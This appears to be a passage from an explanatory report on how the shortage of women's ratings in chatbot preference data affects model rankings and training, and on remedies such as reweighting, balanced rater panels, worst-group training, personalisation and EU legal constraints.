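The largest study of how different groups rank chatbots is HUMAINE, from Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. They recruited separately for 22 groups, each defined by country and either age, ethnicity or politics. One person could take part for several groups, so a 25-year-old Hispanic Democrat could take part three times.

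Participants chose their own topic and sent each message to two unnamed models at once. After at least three messages, they picked a winner or a tie for task performance, communication style, smoothness of the interaction, and trust and safety, and then overall. The researchers paid £9 an hour, and a program warned people who made little effort. This design gives more weight than LMArena does to people who would never visit a voting site for fun.

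Petrova and colleagues then estimated how strongly each kind of person favoured each model. In their statistical model, a chatbot's strength for a given rater is

*s* + (*a* + *e* + *p*) / √3,

where *s* is its general strength and *a*, *e* and *p* are adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. Dividing by √3 keeps the three adjustments together on the same scale as one. For the overall ranking, they weighted the adjustments to match census data, so that each group counted in proportion to its share of the population.

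Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first among the 28 models, with a 95.6% probability of being the best. A model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places across age groups, 1.5 across political groups and 1.3 across ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

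Gender was not one of the study's categories, and the researchers leave it to future work. HUMAINE therefore can't show how much gender matters compared with age. The census weighting doesn't correct for gender either, so if more men than women took part, the overall ranking would lean towards men's preferences. If women and men in the sample favoured different parties, some of the disagreement between them could also appear as political disagreement.

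Outsiders can't fill this gap with the released data, which include each rater's age, ethnicity, politics and country but not gender. Prolific also keeps the conversations private. But it is recontacting participants for a study of their psychology and attitudes, so it could fill the gap by asking them.

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, an update with data up to June 2026, found that age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of the differences in how individuals judged answers. Yet some models, including DeepSeek's, ranked three or four places higher in the United States than in Britain. Many models in the middle of the ranking are almost equally popular, so a slight difference in average taste can move one past several others. Similarly, women's votes could produce a different ranking from men's even if knowing a voter's gender were almost useless for predicting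 that person's choice.

Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025), in *Creativity Benchmark*, compared women's and men's rankings. They recruited 678 people, mostly through advertising and marketing trade bodies, to choose between short campaign ideas that 16 models had written for brands such as Nike. Men made 6,860 of the 11,012 comparisons and women made 3,871, or 36% of the two groups' total.

The leading models overlapped, but the first place differed. The table shows the Bradley–Terry scores that the researchers reported for each group's leaders.

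| Place | Men's votes | Women's votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeepSeek Chat (0.23) | DeepSeek Reasoner (0.19) |
| 2 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.13) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.17) |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 Preview (0.07) | OpenAI o3 and GPT-4.5 Preview (0.10 each) |

Chance could easily explain why men and women ranked different models first. If every model appeared equally often, the standard error of a score would be about 0.06 for men and 0.09 for women. Among women, DeepSeek Reasoner led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by only 0.02. DeepSeek Chat's overall score of 0.18 implies a score of about 0.09 among women, which is 0.14 lower than among men. If women and men had identical tastes, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in five for any given model, and there were 16 models. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because each person made about 16 comparisons on average and one person's choices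 tend to resemble each other. Bhat and colleagues likewise conclude that splitting the votes by gender does not significantly change the ranking.

The study can't rule out a modest difference, though, and it covers only one kind of task. It also shows that a small change can be enough to alter a ranking when models are close. If women's and men's scores had counted equally, DeepSeek Chat's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have shrunk from about 0.04 to 0.01, enough to win only 50.2% of direct comparisons. Few users would notice such a difference, but companies advertise their places in rankings, so coming first could still matter to them.

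## What can developers do, and what does each remedy cost?

Developers can correct a moderate shortage of women's data quite cheaply by giving women's records more weight. They can also recruit balanced panels of raters, train models to do better for the group they serve worst, or tailor answers to different users. Most of these remedies require knowing which users are women, and chatbot services rarely record that. Only a recruited panel can reach women who don't use chatbots.

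### Counting women's records more heavily

Post-stratification gives each record a weight so that every group counts in proportion to its share of the population:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample.

*KorNAT* (2024), a test of how well language models reflect Korean opinion, used this formula for age and gender. People aged 60 and over made up 19.96% of Koreans but only 11.47% of the survey's respondents, so weighting by age alone would count each of their answers 1.74 times.

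If women supply 39% of a chatbot's ratings and the developer wants them to count for half, each woman's rating gets a weight of 0.50/0.39, or 1.28, and each man's gets 0.50/0.61, or 0.82. In the earlier example, where 60% of men and 30% of women prefer answer A, these weights lower the overall preference for A from 48% to 45%, the same result a balanced sample would give.

The cost is extra noise, because the result now depends more on a smaller number of records. Statisticians measure this by the effective sample size,

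(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

If women's share of the records is *w* and the weights make each gender count for half, the effective sample size is 4*w*(1 − *w*) times the original number of records.

| Women's share of records | Weight for women | Weight for men | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 1.28 | 0.82 | 95% |
| 31% | 1.61 | 0.72 | 86% |
| 20% | 2.50 | 0.63 | 64% |
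| 10% | 5.00 | 0.56 | 36% |

If women supply 39% of the ratings, 100,000 weighted ratings are about as informative as 95,000 from a balanced sample. If women supply 20%, they are only as informative as 64,000. The formula assumes that ratings are independent, so the true loss is greater if a few women supply most of the women's ratings. Weighting would then also amplify those few women's tastes.

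Reweighting is better at correcting skewed preferences than at filling gaps in the topics covered. If a dataset contains three questions about menopause, counting each one 1.28 times still leaves the model with three questions to learn from.

Weighting also can't recover the preferences of women who never took part. Suppose that a population has equal numbers of men and women, and that all the men use a chatbot but only half of the women do. Answer A is preferred by 60% of the men, 30% of the women who use the chatbot, and 10% of the women who don't. The weighted data would put the overall preference for A at 45%, but the true figure is 40%, because weighting assumes that women who don't use the chatbot have the same preferences as those who do. A developer can reduce this error by also weighting for traits such as age and education, as KorNAT's researchers did, but only if it knows those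 traits. Wu and Bodhwani similarly argue that training in general can't correct unrepresentative feedback or recover options that nobody offered to the raters.

### Recruiting a balanced panel

A developer can instead choose who supplies the ratings. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares building a preference dataset to running a survey and recommends recording who the raters are so that developers can balance the sample or reweight it later.

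For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people through Prolific. They matched their American and British samples to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere they ran 33 national studies and balanced each by gender where they could. About one in ten participants was not at all familiar with language models, so the panel included people who would be largely missing from a chatbot's own records. Participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, so total pay was roughly £16,000, before fees and staff costs.

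In one study, researchers repeatedly drew panels of 100 American men, found which of 21 models each panel rated highest, and checked how other people had rated that model. People who weren't men tended to like these models less than the ones representative panels picked. This is some of the most direct evidence that a shortage of women can lead to a worse choice for them, although the panels were choosing among finished models rather than training new ones. Small panels also chose worse than large ones. Even a balanced panel can't make one model suit everybody. When Americans saw the most popular model's answer beside those of up to three others, they preferred it at most 45% of the time.

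*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes the Community Alignment dataset, for which Meta's researchers and their colleagues collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. A subset of 2,215 people is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Pay ranged from $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. The whole dataset is about a quarter the size of the million examples behind Meta's heart model.

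The same researchers found that a balanced panel can fail if the answers it sees are too similar. When models wrote four answers to an everyday prompt in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. When the researchers asked for four answers that represented diverse values, 60% did. Models trained on the more varied sets learned to express a chosen value much better, according to an AI judge. The study did not compare women with men, but the problem would apply to them too, because hiring more women won't reveal a preference for a kind of answer that the models never offer.

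Anyone can use PRISM and Community Alignment, but no developer seems to have said publicly that it trained a commercial chatbot on either. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, lists who supplies preference data among the field's open problems. A cheaper option is to draw a representative panel from existing raters, as *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) did with PRISM. However, the paper notes that public preference datasets rarely include enough demographic detail for this.

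### Training for the worst-served group

Even with balanced data, a single score pooled across groups may suit one group badly. Some researchers therefore change the training objective. In MaxMin-RLHF, Chakraborty and colleagues train a separate reward model for each group. Their program starts with two reward models, assigns each rater to the one that better predicts that rater's choices, retrains both, and repeats. This requires a record of which ratings came from the same person, but not of that person's gender. Then, at each step of training the chatbot, the program finds the group that the chatbot serves worst and trains the chatbot to please that group more.

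The researchers tested this on Tulu2-7B, an open model, using GPT-4 to simulate raters from three pairs of groups. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's tastes, chose the trained model's answers over the original model's, averaged over the three pairs.

| Training method | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, equal numbers of raters | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| One reward model, two first-group raters to one | 56.3% | 48.2% |
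| One reward model, ten first-group raters to one | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |

With MaxMin training, the second group gained almost 12 points over the most skewed training, and the first group lost nothing on average. But the MaxMin models appear to have learned from equal numbers of raters from each group, so part of that gain comes from the balanced data. The second group gained about four points over ordinary training on balanced data. The test used only 50 prompts, so chance could explain that difference.

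Protecting the worst-served group can hurt other people more when tastes directly conflict. If the chatbot gives answer A a fraction *x* of the time and B otherwise, its answer suits 0.4 + 0.2*x* of men and 0.7 − 0.4*x* of women. The smaller share is highest at *x* = 0.5, where the answer suits half of each group. Always giving B, which would win a balanced vote, suits 40% of men and 70% of women. Switching from B to the even mix would therefore raise the men's share by ten percentage points and lower the women's by 20. The mix helps women only in comparison with a chatbot that always gives A, which suits 30% of them.

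In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) use group labels to steadily raise the weight of whichever group the model has served worst. In simulations, their method's advantage over ordinary reweighting was smallest when groups differed only in size. When groups were equal in size but had different preferences, ordinary reweighting had no effect, while their method still reduced the worst group's error. They also trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, and their method improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gaps between countries. The researchers warn that prioritizing the worst group can lower average performance, and that the method has little advantage when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn.

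A simpler approach keeps the groups' reward models separate. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) sorted 60 simulated raters into three clusters and trained one reward model for each. The accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. The single reward model that these replaced was an easy standard to beat, since it was right only 46.9% of the time, worse than a coin toss. They did not train a chatbot, which would still have needed a rule for choosing among the three scores. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) separates the groups while training the chatbot itself, by judging each answer against the preferences of its own group.

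### Keeping disagreement in the data

Developers can also keep every rating instead of discarding minority votes. This worked better than taking a majority vote in the toxicity experiment by Ali and colleagues. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* argues that differences over tone, brevity or empathy are real preferences, not labelling errors.

A developer needs several raters for each answer to see disagreement. The Community Alignment dataset has at least ten raters for 2,582 of its prompts. On a fixed budget, using ten raters per prompt instead of one allows only a tenth as many prompts, so the developer would learn more about disagreement but cover fewer subjects.

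*MixDPO* (2026) lets the strength of people's preferences vary. On PRISM, it separated preferred from rejected answers more clearly than standard training did for every demographic trait the researchers examined. Their models were small, and clearer separation may not make users happier. Keeping every vote also preserves any imbalance in who voted, so a developer would still have to reweight the votes.

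### Giving different people different answers

Developers can personalise answers instead of choosing one for everybody. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that learns a different mix of answers for each combination of groups, such as older women with children. The method needs only one comparison from each rater.

One test of the new method used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with groups based on gender, age, coffee expertise, having children and working from home. Distortion was the benefit a group would get from its best single mix of coffees divided by the benefit it actually got. Under a standard method that treats everyone alike, the worst-served group's distortion was 1.28, meaning its best mix would have given it 28% more benefit. The new method reduced this to 1.08. Offering the coffees at random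 gave 1.12, so learning a single mix from everyone served the worst-served group less well than random choice did. In a second test, an AI model simulated people rating explanations of why the sky is blue, and the new method reduced distortion from 1.36 to 1.07.

The method requires knowing which groups each user belongs to, both in training and in use, and its guarantees are weaker for groups with fewer raters. It can't help much if group membership predicts little about people's tastes, as seems to be true of gender.

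Personalising by gender risks stereotyping. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a demographic label can trigger exaggerated associations, and recommend testing models on questions where groups mostly agree. A chatbot that simplified its answers for women would create the fault that tests with swapped names are designed to detect. Learning from each person's own requests and corrections is safer, but it works best for people who chat often, so women who use a chatbot only occasionally would benefit least.

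### How would a developer know who is a woman?

First names are an easy way to infer users' gender, since many accounts already include them. Errors matter fairly little when the aim is only to reweight the data. If women supply 39% of ratings and the method mislabels one in 20 women and one in 20 men, reweighting would raise women's influence to about 48%, close to the intended half. If it mislabels one in five of each, their influence would reach only 43%. Errors matter more in personalisation, where each one gives someone answers meant for another group.

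Asking people is more accurate, and it lets non-binary users describe themselves. PRISM's participants could choose male, female or non-binary, write their own description, or decline to answer. Users of a commercial chatbot may be less willing to answer, and those who decline may differ from those who don't. A developer needs to ask only a random sample of users. With a sample of 1,000, it could estimate women's share to within about three percentage points if most people answered. The survey could also show whether women were less satisfied or rated fewer answers.

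Guessing gender from conversations is the worst option. Models may do it poorly, and their mistakes would be systematic. A program might label a woman who asks about engineering as a man, so the reweighted data would overrepresent women who fit the stereotype. Guessing would also mean profiling people who chose not to state their gender.

Some methods don't need gender labels, such as MaxMin-RLHF and the one Hashimoto and colleagues tested on autocomplete. But MaxMin-RLHF groups similar raters into clusters that may not correspond to women and men, and a developer without any gender data can't check whether women benefited.

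### What EU law requires

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, gender is ordinary personal data, without the stricter protection given to special categories such as health and sexual orientation. A developer still needs a lawful basis for using it and may collect only what its purpose requires. In January 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered a French rail company that made customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when buying tickets. The court held that tailoring commercial messages to a customer's presumed gender did not make this information essential to the contract. A chatbot company that required users to state their gender could face the same objection. An optional question, with a clear explanation that the company will use the answers to check for bias, would probably be easier to defend. Guessing gender from chats is riskier, because messages about pregnancy or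 menopause can reveal health information.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires data to be sufficiently representative of the people concerned only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because many people use it. Companies that supply general-purpose models must document their training data, including any methods for detecting bias, and publish a summary of the data. The Act doesn't set a minimum share for women's data or require the summary to give women's share of the user data.

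### More women users, and more openness

The most obvious remedy is for women to use chatbots more. In the Shorenstein Center's survey, women were less likely than men to report some kinds of workplace support, such as training, and this support was associated with greater use among both women and men. Employers could offer more of it, but the survey doesn't show how much that would raise women's use.

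Increasing women's use of chatbots is a slow way to balance the data. If men's activity stayed the same, women would have to use chatbots 56% more to raise their share from 39% to 50%. Reweighting achieves the same balance immediately, though it reduces the effective sample size by 5%. But new users also bring new kinds of request, which reweighting can't add.

The Shorenstein Center asks whether women have equal access to AI that adds value to their lives, equal influence over how companies develop it, and equal visibility in public discussion. It argues that more use or trust should not be a goal in itself. Some women avoid chatbots because they object to them or don't trust them with personal information. Urging these women to chat more to improve a company's data would put the company's needs before theirs. A paid panel, which people can join or refuse, is a fairer way to get their views.

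Campaigners have asked for broader changes. In 2024, UN Women's *Artificial intelligence and gender equality* urged developers to check their data for misrepresentation, use representative data and hire more diverse teams. In June 2026, the organisation called for gender equality and women's experiences to shape every stage of AI, from development to governance, according to Carmo's *AI is getting women wrong as gender bias persists, data reveals*. Its digital lead, Jayathma Wickramanayake, described bias as "a choice that we make over and over in training data", as well as in design and policy. UN Women's *AI is already rewriting reality for billions of people* adds that only 24 of 138 countries mentioned gender in a national AI strategy, and only 18 had substantive measures. These demands are mostly about stereotypes and women's place in the industry, so a company could meet many of them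 without counting how many of its ratings came from women.

Calls for better records address the problem more directly. UN Women's *Partnering for gender responsive AI* (2025) lists more data broken down by gender among its priorities, and Data2X's *Gender Data and Equitable AI* (2025) recommends bias audits and standard documentation for datasets. For a chatbot, the most useful figures would be women's share of the training conversations, the user ratings and the paid raters, with an explanation of how each was estimated. A company could publish these figures without releasing anyone's chats. Outsiders could then distinguish a company that gets 45% of its ratings from women, and has little to correct, from one that gets 20%.
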